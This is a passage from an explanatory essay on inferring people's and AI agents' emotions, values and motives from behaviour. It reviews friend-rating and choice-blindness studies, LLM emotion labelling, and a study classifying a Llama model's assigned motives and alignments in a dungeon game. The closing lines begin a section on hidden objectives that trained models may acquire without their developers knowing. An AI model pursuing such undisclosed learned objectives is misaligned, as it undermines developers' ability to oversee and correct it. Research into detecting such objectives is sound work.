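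The language models did best overall because they found more of the authors' emotions. People similar to the author did about as well as the models, or better, on grief, sadness and curiosity. Majority voting may explain some of the models' lead, because a label counted only if most of the group chose it, and the models generally agreed with one another more than people did. When the researchers scored people individually, those similar to the author found 39% of the author's emotions on average, compared with 29% by majority vote, although the two averages aren't directly comparable.

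Readers identified emotions well when authors used plain words such as "happy" or "thank you". They did badly when a post had few clues or came from a conversation they couldn't see. One author introduced a pet dove called Toki in two short sentences and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. A reader could guess that the author was pleased and still miss all three labels. Some of the disagreement comes from having 28 options, several of them close in meaning.

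The authors' labels aren't a perfect standard either, so a low score doesn't always mean that the reader was wrong. Authors chose the emotions they thought a post expressed, which may differ from what they felt, and some of the posts could have been nearly a year old. Many authors also called a post neutral when its wording seemed emotional. Li and colleagues suspected that some labels were careless but kept them, because nobody else could verify what the author had felt.

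The language models in the study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2023 and 2024. Several generations of models have followed, so 0.40 isn't an estimate of what current models can do. Newer models may make better use of the clues in a post, but they can't recover information the post doesn't contain. Li and colleagues give the example of someone who writes only that they got a cup of coffee. The writer may be delighted, bored or exhausted, and a reader who knows nothing else about them has little evidence of which.

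## Beliefs and values judged by people who know each other

A friend or relative may have years of evidence about someone, while a stranger who reads a single post has very little. If even close friends judge beliefs and values worse than behaviour, that would support the idea that deeper states are harder to infer. The evidence is mixed. People who know each other agree less about each other's particular beliefs and attitudes than about visible behaviour, but they agree about broad values nearly as well as about personality traits.

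Most of this research measures self-other agreement, and correlations of around 0.5 are common between close acquaintances. Suppose a woman and her friend each say whether she cares about tradition more or less than the average person. If the correlation is 0.5 and the ratings follow a bell curve, they will give the same answer about two times in three, compared with half the time if they were guessing.

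### What roommates can see

In *The Accuracy of Roommate Ratings of Behaviors versus Beliefs* (2014), Paunonen and Kam asked people to rate their roommates on narrow examples of personality traits. Some examples were behaviours that a roommate could observe, and others were attitudes or beliefs linked to the traits. Roommates' ratings generally matched people's self-ratings more closely for behaviours than for beliefs. Raters were also more likely to assume that a roommate resembled them in attitudes and beliefs than in behaviour.

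This supports fairly directly the claim that deeper states are harder to judge. A roommate can see how often someone goes to parties, but may never learn whether she thinks they are a waste of time. However, roommates aren't always close, and may have little reason to discuss their beliefs.

*How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* shows a similar pattern for 30 traits in Czech, Estonian, Flemish and German samples. Average agreement was 0.56 for assertiveness, which people show whenever they speak up in a group. It was lowest, at 0.32, for openness to values, which is roughly the willingness to question social, political and religious standards. Many people may never see whether their friends are willing to do so.

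Knowing someone for a long time doesn't always lead to close agreement about what they are like. In *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility*, informants had known the person they rated for 14 years on average. Agreement was 0.47 for intellectual modesty, but only 0.34 for open-mindedness and 0.28 for engagement with ideas. The modesty questions include whether someone wants people to know how intelligent they are. People who want this tend to make it obvious, so a mental state can be easy to see even when it isn't closely tied to any particular action.

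### Broad values and personality traits

Researchers had reasons to expect values to be harder to judge than traits. *Human values and subjective well-being* (Dobewall, 2013) cites psychologists who thought values might be too private or subjective for others to judge accurately. A single behaviour can also express several values, and people can act on the same value in many different ways.

But another theory of personality predicts that values are easier to observe than traits, because it treats traits as basic tendencies and values as something that develops when those tendencies interact with a particular environment. Since the two theories disagree about whether values or traits are deeper, comparing values with traits tests the effect of depth only indirectly.

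Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*, made this comparison in two Estonian samples of about 100 people each. Participants rated their own values and personality traits, and someone who knew them well rated them on the same questionnaires. One values questionnaire described imaginary people, such as someone who thinks it is important to be rich, and asked how similar the participant was to each. The other used Estonian nouns that name things people value. These are the median correlations, before and after a correction for measurement error:

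| What people rated | Agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Four broad groups of values | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Six Estonian value factors | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Five broad personality traits | 0.51 | 0.68 |

The correction estimates what the agreement would be if both people's ratings were free of random error. It divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities, which show how consistently the questions in each one measure the same thing. No real questionnaire is free of random error, so the uncorrected figures better describe what a researcher could learn from a friend's answers.

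This is good evidence against a large gap between values and traits, but the samples were too small to rule out a moderate one. With 100 people, a measured correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true one from about 0.34 to 0.63. Some questions about values also describe habits. Acquaintances will usually notice that someone "likes surprises" or seeks every chance to have fun, which may make these values easier to judge than a principle people rarely have to act on.

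Dobewall also reports a study of 1,251 Estonians in which people's ratings of their own happiness and life satisfaction correlated at 0.55 with ratings by others who knew them well. Although nobody can observe life satisfaction directly, agreement about it was at least as high as for the typical trait in the smaller study.

### Narrower values

Agreement falls when the questions become more specific. *Value structure and priorities* (Skimina and Cieciuch, 2018) studied 422 Polish people in close pairs, mostly friends, spouses and romantic partners. Each person rated their own values and the other person's. Agreement was between 0.44 and 0.56 for the four broad groups of values, but averaged 0.35 for 19 narrower values.

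Here are six of the 19:

| Value | Agreement | Corrected agreement | Real similarity | Assumed similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Tradition | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Freedom to form one's own ideas | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Humility | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Being a dependable friend | 0.20 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Maintaining one's public image | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

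Some of the low agreement comes from short questionnaires. Only two or three questions measured each value, and the answers to the questions about humility were not very consistent. Correcting for this inconsistency raises agreement about humility from 0.27 to 0.56, which moves it from below agreement about concern for nature to above it (0.41 after correction). A researcher who looked only at the uncorrected figures could conclude that humility is hard for others to see, when the questionnaire had measured it poorly.

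Narrow personality traits are hard to judge too. Skimina and Cieciuch cite an earlier study in which agreement about them also averaged 0.35. They also cite Lee and colleagues (2009), who found that agreement was about as high for the two main dimensions of values as for basic traits, but lower for ten specific values than for narrow traits. The breadth of the trait or value being judged therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it is a trait or a value.

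Skimina and Cieciuch also describe a 2016 study by McDonald and Letzring, in which participants rated values as more visible than traits but judged individual traits more accurately. The qualities that seem easiest to see may therefore not be the ones people judge best. Similarly, viewers of the tennis photographs believed they could read an emotion from a face that didn't reveal it.

### Filling the gaps with one's own views

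When people don't know what a friend believes, they can guess that the friend shares their beliefs. Psychologists call this assumed similarity, and measure it by the correlation between raters' ratings of themselves and their ratings of the other person. They measure real similarity by the correlation between the two people's self-ratings.

Assuming similarity can be reasonable, because if friends tend to share political views, a person's own views are evidence about a friend's. By Bayes' rule, the assumption should matter most when the rater knows little else. That would explain why the roommates in Paunonen and Kam's study relied on it more for beliefs than for behaviour. It becomes a mistake when people assume more similarity than there is, or keep assuming it after the friend has given evidence against it.

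In the Polish pairs, assumed similarity was low for every value and usually close to real similarity. The largest gap was for freedom to form one's own ideas, where assumed similarity was 0.18 and real similarity was 0.04. Removing the effect of assumed similarity reduced agreement by at most 0.02 for any value, so these raters must have relied mainly on other knowledge.

Knowing someone well doesn't seem to prevent projection altogether. Lee and colleagues found assumed similarity in well-acquainted pairs for two personality traits, honesty-humility and openness to experience. They suggested that it appeared in these traits because both are closely connected to values.

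Part of the difference may come from how researchers calculate the scores. Someone who rates every statement highly, both for themselves and for a friend, will seem to assume that the two of them are similar, even without having thought about the friend. Skimina and Cieciuch removed this effect by measuring each rating against the rater's average.

### How friends find out

Years of acquaintance can give a friend several kinds of evidence. In Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, the starting point is a model by the psychologist David Funder, in which an accurate judgement requires four things:

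1. The person does something relevant to the trait.
2. The observer is in a position to see or hear it.
3. The observer notices it.
4. The observer interprets it correctly.

Failure at any one step prevents an accurate judgement. Suppose a man strongly opposes assisted dying. His colleagues may see him every day for ten years without the subject coming up, which is a failure at the first step. But his sister could learn his view in one evening if a relative fell ill.

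Connelly and Ones combined results from 263 samples, in which 44,178 people were rated. They found that seeing someone more often improved accuracy, but a substantial improvement required a close personal relationship. Closeness helped most with traits that are hard to see, such as emotional stability, and very little with traits on which people strongly want to look good, such as agreeableness.

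Friends can learn about some hidden states because people confide in them. A person may look calm at work but tell a close friend about lying awake worrying. The anxiety still doesn't show in the person's behaviour at work, but the friend has evidence that colleagues lack. However, people may go on hiding their selfishness from friends, because they care about their friends' opinion too.

Friends also see each other in varied situations, where different values are likely to affect what they do. A colleague might see a woman's generosity only when her manager is present. A friend who has travelled with her, borrowed money from her and watched her deal with a rude neighbour has a better chance of seeing what she does when generosity brings her no credit. Repeated observations also give stronger evidence of a lasting value, as with the passer-by who stopped on 20 occasions.

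Finally, friends can tell each other what they believe and value. A friend can ask the vegetarian shopper why she avoids meat, which an observer in the supermarket could not work out from her choices. Her answer is evidence, even though she might not tell the truth.

Studies that score friends' ratings against self-reports can misjudge accuracy when friends repeat what they have been told. Suppose people's descriptions of their own values correlate at 0.6 with their real values. One friend mostly repeats what the person says, so the friend's ratings correlate at 0.8 with the self-report but, if the friend has no other source of information, only 0.48 with the real values. Another friend ignores what the person says and judges by behaviour. This friend's ratings correlate at 0.6 with the real values but, if the errors are independent, only 0.36 with the self-report. The second friend is more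 accurate, but the first would score much higher in a study of self-other agreement.

### Friends, self-reports and recorded behaviour

Researchers have often treated a person's own answers as the truth. Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, note that 70% of the studies that assessed personality in one leading journal in 2003 used only self-reports. To test this practice, they needed a record of behaviour that came from neither the people themselves nor their friends.

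Participants in a study by Vazire and Mehl wore a small digital recorder and a microphone for four days, so that researchers could count how often they talked, laughed, argued or listened to music. The study compared these counts with the participants' own ratings of their daily behaviour and with ratings by their closest friends and relatives. The friends and relatives were as accurate as the participants. In many cases, each of the two ratings also helped predict behaviour beyond what the other could.

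Friends had done even better in some earlier laboratory studies that Vazire and Mehl review. In one, independent codings of people's behaviour correlated on average at 0.44 with reports by people who knew them and at 0.28 with self-reports. In another, participants worked together on a management task. Their judgements of each other's performance agreed with psychologists' judgements at 0.84, compared with 0.58 for their judgements of their own performance.

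By contrast, people's judgements of themselves tended to match their own later reports of feelings or events better than their friends' judgements did. This may show that people know their feelings better than anyone else does. But it could also be because someone who describes themselves too favourably on one questionnaire is likely to do the same on the next.

Beer and Vazire (2017), in *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*, recorded 87 people over two days and collected ratings from the participants, their acquaintances and strangers. They were testing a theory that people judge themselves better on some traits, while others judge them better on the rest. The effects were modest, so the results are a weak basis for deciding who knows which trait best.

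These recordings provide ground truth about behaviour, but not about values. They can show that a man argues often, which his friends may know better than he does, but not whether he argues because he cares about justice or because he likes to win.

Self-ratings of values may also be too flattering. In the Polish study, people rated themselves higher than their friends and partners rated them on concern for those close to them and for nature, and lower on desire for money and power. Correlations between self-ratings and others' ratings don't reveal consistent differences like these. Either people flatter themselves, or others put too much weight on selfish behaviour, and the ratings alone can't show which.

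### Explaining a choice

People can be wrong about why they did something even when they have no reason to flatter themselves. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers suggested that position had affected their choice, nearly all denied it.

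In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words. Some of the pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", were meant to bring a particular answer to mind when the students later had to name, for example, a brand of detergent. Memorising these pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. When explaining why they had named Tide, students rarely mentioned the word pairs and were more likely to say that it was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

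Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using a general theory of what causes such behaviour, instead of observing their own thinking. They described experiments in which outsiders guessed what would influence participants' judgements. The guesses were very similar to what the participants reported, and both were often wrong. If this is right, a person's explanation of why they donated may be little better than an intelligent stranger's guess.

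Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had made their claim hard to refute, because they could dismiss any correct explanation from a participant as a lucky guess based on a general theory. Smith and Miller also pointed out that many participants saw only one version of the experiment, so they couldn't make the comparison that would have revealed the effect. A shopper who makes one choice has no easy way to learn that shoppers tend to favour the right-hand side.

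In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that the accuracy of people's reports about their own thinking depends on what researchers ask and when. People can usually report what they are paying attention to during a task, but they do worse when asked later about causes they never paid attention to. Someone describing their thoughts while solving a puzzle is therefore likely to be more accurate than someone explaining why they bought something yesterday.

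Nisbett and Wilson's argument is also compatible with people knowing their own values. They distinguished the process that leads to a judgement from its content, and accepted that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. The shoppers could be wrong about why they picked one pair and still be right that they valued quality. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against people's explanations of particular actions than against their answers to a values questionnaire.

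### Defending a choice one never made

Later experiments tested whether people would notice if someone else changed their answer. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked them to explain their choice. On three of these trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected.

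Participants noticed the switch immediately only 13% of the time. Counting those who said later that they had suspected something, they detected about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they explained why they preferred a face they had turned down, with about as much detail and confidence as for choices they had actually made. Some mentioned a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, which can't have been the reason for the original choice. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

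Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg extended the method to moral opinions in 2012. They gave 160 people a clipboard survey of statements about moral principles or current issues. After participants rated their agreement, a hidden mechanism reversed the meaning of two statements and left the ratings in place. When the researchers asked participants to discuss their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said.

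This result is more worrying for research on values than the switched photographs, because moral surveys cover much the same topics as values questionnaires. But participants who missed a change may still have had an opinion. They may have trusted the written page more than their memory, or thought they had misread the statement the first time. Participants also noticed many of the changes, so the study is evidence that some moral answers are weakly held, not that people have no stable values.

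Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected the switch 80% of the time. So people may know more about their own choices than an ordinary question brings out. But such interviews take much longer than questionnaires, and few studies of values use them.

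The studies of friends also limit how much we can doubt self-reports. If people made up their values each time someone asked, their answers would not correlate at 0.5 with an acquaintance's. The agreement must come from something they share, such as the person's real values, visible habits or a story the person has told about themselves for years. If it comes from the story, and the story is wrong, the friend can sincerely repeat the person's mistake.

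### Values and goals in written replies

Language models now do a version of the friend's task from text alone. Wu and colleagues test how well a model can predict a person's unseen reply to a post, book or message. In most of the datasets, the model also receives a profile of the person, which another model wrote from up to 20 of their earlier replies. The model then writes a predicted reply, and a third model, the judge, compares it with the real one.

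The judge scores beliefs, goals, values, stances and emotions separately. A stance is a position on a particular issue, such as opposing a new tax. To score values, for example, the judge picks out one to three key points about values in the real reply. It then rates how well the predicted reply reflects each of them, and takes off points for anything unsupported or contradictory. These are the scores of the model that Wu and colleagues trained, HumanLM, on a scale from 0 to 100:

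| Source of the replies | Beliefs | Goals | Values | Stances | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on news videos | 10.9 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 14.1 | 11.8 |
| Book reviews | 16.7 | 34.0 | 39.8 | 39.5 | 28.4 |
| Advice on personal conflicts | 26.9 | 39.7 | 46.9 | 49.9 | 29.1 |
| Comments on political blogs | 19.2 | 18.1 | 24.2 | 22.7 | 16.9 |
| Messages to an AI assistant | 13.3 | 8.9 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 12.8 |
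| Business emails | 39.8 | 12.7 | 30.8 | 32.4 | 42.9 |

Values score higher than goals in every dataset except the comments on news videos, where the two are almost equal. If depth were the main difficulty, goals should score higher. Qwen3-8b, the model HumanLM is based on, also scores higher on values than on goals in five of the six datasets without the special training, so the training isn't responsible for this pattern.

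One likely reason is that the profiles include eight to twelve phrases about the person's values and worldview. The model can use these for a new reply, as a friend can use what they already know, but it has to work out the person's goal for that occasion. But profiles can't be the whole explanation, because values also score slightly higher in the messages to an AI assistant, where the model has no profile.

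Values may also be easier to match than goals because the judge can describe them more broadly. Suppose someone asks for advice about a sister who insulted them at a wedding. The real reply tells them to cut off contact, while the predicted reply tells them to talk to her calmly. The judge could find respect in both replies and give a high score for values, even though their goals are opposite. In the business emails, the writer's goal may also be hard to predict because it may depend on a meeting or phone call that isn't in the model's input.

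The larger problem is that the judge infers the "true" value from the reply. A commenter might praise family loyalty because such comments are popular on the forum. The judge would probably record loyalty as the commenter's value and give a high score to a model that predicted the same kind of comment. The table therefore shows how well HumanLM predicts the values expressed in a reply, which may not be the writer's own.

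Using a second judge doesn't solve this problem, because both judges read the same replies and could draw the same wrong conclusion from them. Wu and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with a different language model as the judge, and it ranked the systems in the same order. This agreement only makes it less likely that the ranking depends on one judge's peculiarities.

Wu and colleagues also asked 111 people to write their own reply to a Reddit post and compare it with replies from three models. Participants rated HumanLM's reply the most similar in 41.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two. They rated the similarity of the whole reply but didn't say whether the model had understood what they valued. If they had also filled in a values questionnaire, the researchers could have compared the model with a friend on the same scale.

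## Motives and value systems of simulated agents

Researchers who assign an agent's values know what those values are without having to infer them from its replies. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Jason Starace and Terence Soule, computer scientists at the University of Idaho, told a language model which character to play in a simple adventure game, then trained classifiers to identify the character from the way the model played. The classifiers identified the character's motive almost every time, but its value system only about a third of the time. The gap is large and well measured, but probably isn't due to values being more deeply hidden than motives.

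### Thirty-six characters in a dungeon

The player was Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024. Each character had one of four motives and one of nine value systems, giving 36 profiles. The motives were Wealth, Safety, Wanderlust (exploring as much as possible) and Speed (taking as few turns as possible).

The value systems came from the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. Each one combines a moral position (good, neutral or evil) with an attitude to rules (lawful, neutral or chaotic). For example, a Lawful Good character does good and respects the rules, and a True Neutral character is neutral in both respects. Starace and Soule call these "belief systems", but they are closer to values because they concern what the character treats as right and wrong.

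In the main version of the game, the character had to find the exit from a grid of 100 rooms within 200 turns. Some rooms contained an item to take or leave. Others contained a moral dilemma, where the character could engage with the situation, disrupt it or ignore it for the moment. The researchers gave every choice points for how well it suited each motive or value system. Here are the points for two items, first for taking the item and then for leaving it:

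| Item | Wealth | Safety | Wanderlust | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Idol | 10 / 0 | 1 / 9 | 4 / 6 | 0 / 10 |
| Wheel of Time | 7 / 3 | 2 / 8 | 9 / 1 | 4 / 6 |

The idol is valuable but heavy, so a character who wants wealth should take it and one who wants speed should leave it. Items like this can reveal a motive quickly. Suppose a character always takes an item worth 10 points to it, takes one worth 4 points 40% of the time, and so on in proportion. If all four motives are equally likely at first, seeing a character take the idol raises the probability of Wealth from 25% to 67%, and seeing it take three such items raises the probability to 94%.

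Before each action, the character also asked a question about the room or the available actions. Its instructions were not to mention its motive or value system.

### Filters and classifiers

The model played 17,411 games, with about 1.6 million recorded steps. Starace and Soule removed unfinished games, games with fewer than 25 steps, and games in which the model played out of character, which they defined as earning less than 70% of the points available to the assigned profile. In an earlier version of the paper, no more than 4,064 games, less than a quarter of the total, were left after they filtered the games and balanced the profiles.

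They used 70% of the remaining games to train the classifiers, 15% to choose between settings and 15% for the final test. They kept all the steps from one game in the same group, because otherwise a classifier could have done well on the test just by recognising games that were partly in its training data.

The researchers used an LSTM to infer the motives and a transformer to infer the value systems. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory of it. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can compare different steps directly. Both networks received descriptions of the rooms, items and dilemmas, so their input included the options the character had turned down.

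The classifiers' input also included the character's questions, some of which strongly hinted at its motives. A character that asks, "Can I tell what that scepter is worth from here?" probably wants wealth. But the questions can't explain the overall result, because on both tasks an LSTM scored the same with and without them.

### What the classifiers recovered

The final results were:

| | Motives | Value systems |
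|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 4 | 9 |
| Correct by random guessing | 25% | 11.1% |
| Correct answers from the classifier | 98–100% | 34.0% |
| Bits needed to be certain | 2.00 | 3.17 |
| Bits recovered | 1.95 | 0.52 |

The last row shows the mutual information between the true label and the classifier's answer. The classifiers recovered about 97% of the information needed to identify the motive and 16% of that needed to identify the value system.

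The classifier's wrong answers about value systems still contained some information. If it had recognised all nine equally well and spread its errors evenly, an accuracy of 34% would have given only about 0.27 bits. It gave nearly twice that, probably because it often confused a value system with a similar one. An observer who only wanted to know whether a character was roughly good or evil would therefore do better than the 34% suggests.

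Accuracy ranged from 23.2% for the hardest value system to 59.4% for the easiest. The published table wrongly gives the average for the three chaotic value systems as 29.2%, but their individual scores average 39.2%. With this correction, chaotic characters were easier to recognise than average rather than harder.

The earlier version of the paper reported a much higher accuracy for value systems, 48.9%. Starace and Soule had trained that classifier in nine stages, starting with pairs of opposites such as Lawful Good and Chaotic Evil and adding more similar characters later. But they split the games into training and validation sets again at each stage, so the classifier could be validated on games it had already trained on. In the later version, they split the games only once, and training in stages gave 28.2% at best, slightly less than the 29.3% from ordinary training. The single split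 may explain much of the drop from 48.9%. Further tuning of the ordinary method produced the final 34.0%.

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published *Behavioral Inference at Scale* in 2026. At the reviewers' request, the researchers also tested both classifiers on the same games to see how often they got both the motive and the value system right. They did so 34.0% of the time, the same rate as for value systems alone, because the motive classifier was almost never wrong.

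### Why evil characters stood out

The classifiers recognised evil characters more easily than good ones. In the earlier version, average accuracy was 68% for the three evil value systems and 35% for the three good ones. Starace and Soule attribute this to how distinctive the characters' actions are. Evil characters steal, betray and harm, which the others rarely do. Good characters help people, but so do characters who follow helpful rules or want to keep a balance between good and evil.

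Suppose a third of characters are good, a third neutral and a third evil, and they come across a captive:

| Character | Frees the captive | Exploits the captive | Ignores the captive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Neutral | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Evil | 10% | 80% | 10% |

A character that exploits the captive has an 84% probability of being evil, but one that frees the captive has only a 56% probability of being good, even though good characters do what is expected of them more reliably than evil ones. The strength of the inference depends on how rarely the other characters do the same thing, as it does when inferring anger from a scowl.

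Starace and Soule connect this to a distinction in moral philosophy between negative duties, which forbid particular acts such as betrayal, and positive duties, which require people to do good without specifying how. Someone can break the duty not to betray only by betraying somebody, but can benefit others in countless ways, including by leaving them alone. This is a plausible reason to expect the same pattern outside the game, but it depends on evil characters acting openly, since a thief who behaves well when watched would be as hard to identify as anyone else.

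Part of the difference in the earlier version arose because the classifier tended to label uncertain cases "evil" and almost never predicted "True Neutral". A classifier that labelled every character evil would identify all the evil ones, so a high score for evil characters can partly reflect mislabelling others as evil. Only 1% of True Neutral characters were identified correctly. In the later version, even the hardest value system reached 23.2%, about twice the rate of guessing.

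### Reluctant villains

The model's safety training might also have made evil characters easier to spot. Developers train models like Llama to refuse harmful requests, so the model may play a villain hesitantly or strangely, and a classifier could learn to recognise this behaviour instead of the villainy.

*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) describes a test in which language models portrayed fictional characters at four moral levels, from heroes to villains. The portrayals became steadily less faithful as the characters became less moral. This suggests that models play villains differently from other characters, though it doesn't show that an observer would find villains easier to identify.

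Starace and Soule give three reasons to doubt that safety training explains their result:

- The classifier identified the motives of evil characters as well as those of other characters, which would be surprising if safety training had disrupted their play.
- The three evil value systems were not equally easy to recognise. In the earlier version, their scores ranged from 60% to 72%.
- The researchers had already removed games in which the model often failed to choose the evil option.

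The third reason is the strongest, because outright refusals would have lost points. The first is weaker, since a model could hesitate to exploit a captive and still pick up every golden idol it finds. The second is also weaker, because safety training could affect some kinds of evil more than others. Starace and Soule accept that their arguments aren't decisive and suggest repeating the experiment with models that have had less safety training. If evil characters became harder to recognise, safety training would probably be part of the explanation.

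### More dilemmas, little more accuracy

The researchers also tried to get more evidence about values by increasing the share of rooms with a moral dilemma from 30% to 81%. They reduced the share with items from 60% to 15%.

An LSTM's accuracy on value systems rose only from 19.2% to 23.0%. Its accuracy on motives rose from 99.7% to 99.9%, even though only a quarter of the rooms designed to reveal motives remained. The original game must have contained far more evidence about motives than the classifier needed.

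Repeated observation produced only a small gain for value systems, though it helped a lot in the example of the passer-by. This may be because closely related value systems could earn the same points for the same choice. In a dilemma where Lawful Good and Neutral Good characters should both free the captive, an observer could not tell them apart even if they played perfectly, and adding more dilemmas of this kind would not help.

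Starace and Soule conclude that the limit is fundamental rather than due to a lack of data. Their experiment can't show this because they ran it only on LSTMs. The transformer later reached 34.0% in the game with more dilemmas, so the LSTM had not extracted all the available evidence. Measuring how much the extra dilemmas added would require testing the transformer on both versions of the game.

### Behaviour from other models

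The researchers also applied their classifiers to games played by other language models. The score for motives fell from nearly perfect to between 0.59 and 0.64, compared with about 0.25 for random guessing. The score for value systems fell to between 0.11 and 0.22, compared with about 0.11 for random guessing.

The classifiers could therefore still partly recognise motives, but their accuracy on value systems was at or not far above chance. Much of what they had learned must have been specific to the way Llama plays these characters. For example, one model's Lawful Good character might report a theft, while another's might try to persuade the thief to return the money. The other models may also have phrased their questions differently or followed their assigned profiles less closely.

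This test is closer than the main one to the situation of someone who meets an unfamiliar AI system and won't have thousands of its games labelled with the right answers. Relying on the near-perfect result for motives would lead that person to expect far too much.

The low scores suggest that the signs of a value system mostly differ from one model to the next. The other models' behaviour may still contain much information about their assigned values, and a classifier trained on those models' own games might do as well as the one trained on Llama's.

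### Two states at the same depth

Starace and Soule describe their result as a difference between inferring goals and inferring values. In their game, a character's value system doesn't lead to its motive. They combined every value system with every motive, so knowing that a character wants wealth doesn't show whether it is good or evil. The gap would be strong evidence that traits further removed from action are harder to infer if value systems led to motives and motives led to actions.

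Motives and value systems both last for the whole game and lead to particular goals. The Wealth motive leads to the goal of getting the idol, and being Lawful Good leads to the goal of freeing a captive, so each is two steps from the action. Some of the motives would also count as values in psychology, since Schwartz's theory includes security among the basic values. The inequality that limits what an action can reveal about a deeper state therefore doesn't predict the gap between the two tasks, and other differences between them must explain it.

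Nine value systems are harder to tell apart than four motives, especially since some of the nine are similar, but this can't be the whole explanation. In the earlier version, a classifier choosing between two opposite value systems was right 85% to 92% of the time. (The problem with dividing the games again didn't affect these scores, because no value system appeared in more than one of the opposite pairs.) If errors were about equally common in both directions, this accuracy corresponds to 0.39 to 0.60 of the 1 bit needed. So even with this easier choice, the classifier recovered a smaller share of the information than it did when choosing among four motives.

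Using different networks for the two tasks doesn't explain the gap either. In the game with more dilemmas, an LSTM did both tasks and scored 99.9% on motives and 23.0% on value systems.

The instructions to the model may have mattered more. The prompt for Wealth included the rule that if something has value, "you must have it", and the prompts for the other motives also described what kind of items to look for, so they were close to direct instructions about which items to take. For the value systems, the prompt gave the name and referred the model to a Dungeons & Dragons handbook. The model had to recall the definition and infer what, say, a Neutral Good character would do about a captive.

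A fairer comparison would use equally concrete instructions for both. The researchers could tell a Lawful Good character to free captives and obey signs, or tell a wealth-seeking character only to act like a merchant. The gap might then shrink considerably. If it did, the result would still be meaningful, because people's values are often vague too. But vagueness would explain the gap, and a state at any depth can be vague.

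### What an assigned profile records

The advantage of assigning profiles over studying friends is that the researchers know the right answer for every game. But the label in this experiment records only the character assigned in the prompt. It doesn't show that the model held that character's values in any deeper sense, just as a script doesn't show what an actor cares about. An objective that the model acquired in training could affect its behaviour whatever character it was assigned.

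The label may not describe the performance correctly. If Llama played True Neutral and Lawful Neutral characters in the same way, no observer could tell them apart. The classifier's low score would then show that the model did not follow part of its instructions, rather than that values are hard to infer from behaviour.

The filter reduces this worry by removing games in which the model strayed far from its character. But it relies on points the researchers assigned, which are sometimes odd. For example, they describe the Wheel of Time as attractive to characters who want speed, but those characters earn more points for leaving it. Similar value systems can also earn the same points, so a game can pass the filter without distinguishing its character from one with similar values.

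The filter also makes the classifiers' task easier than an ordinary observer's. The researchers knew the assigned profile, so they could remove games that didn't fit it. An observer trying to discover someone's values doesn't know them yet, and so can't discard the behaviour that conflicts with them.

*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) includes a similar check on simulated agents with assigned moral types. A language model estimated each agent's type from its actions. Most of its estimates were correct in each of the four settings, but it sometimes confused agents who cared mainly about relatives with agents who returned favours, because both helped others in similar ways. Assigned values can therefore be fairly easy to recognise when the types are distinct enough. The confusion between the two helpful types also fits Starace and Soule's explanation of why good characters are hard to tell apart.

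### How much a better classifier could find

A classifier's accuracy can't establish the theoretical limit of what behaviour can reveal, although Starace and Soule suggested in the earlier version of their paper that 48.9% was approaching it. By the data-processing inequality, the 0.52 bits the classifier recovered are only a lower bound on the information in the games, which may contain much more.

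Tuning the transformer's settings raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 34.0%, a larger gain than the LSTM got from the extra dilemmas. The 1.6 million steps came from only about 300 training games for each value system, judging by the number of games in the earlier version, so the classifiers had fewer independent examples than steps. More games, or a modern language model that read the whole record of each game, might give better results.

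Better methods have so far helped much more with motives than with value systems. In the first version of the game, which had only 25 rooms and about eight decisions per game, a simple statistical classifier correctly identified 51.2% of motives and 24.4% of value systems, both about twice the rate of guessing. Longer games and neural networks raised the score for motives to nearly 100%, but the LSTMs did no better on value systems than the simple classifier. This is evidence that these nine value systems are hard to recognise in this game, though the gap between the two scores could still change a great deal.

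Researchers can also study how AI agents behave when nobody has given them a character to play. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents' traits using 27,803 records of 80 models working on public benchmarks. This avoids the problems of role-play and covers a much wider range of behaviour than a dungeon does. But the records aren't labelled with the agents' values, so researchers would need another source of ground truth to check any inferences about them.

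## Hidden objectives of trained AI models

A prompt can give a language model a goal, as it did in the dungeon game, but a model also acquires objectives in training. Its developers know exactly what they rewarded but may not know which objectives it learned, because several objectives can earn the same reward in training and lead to different behaviour later.

### The coin and the right-hand wall

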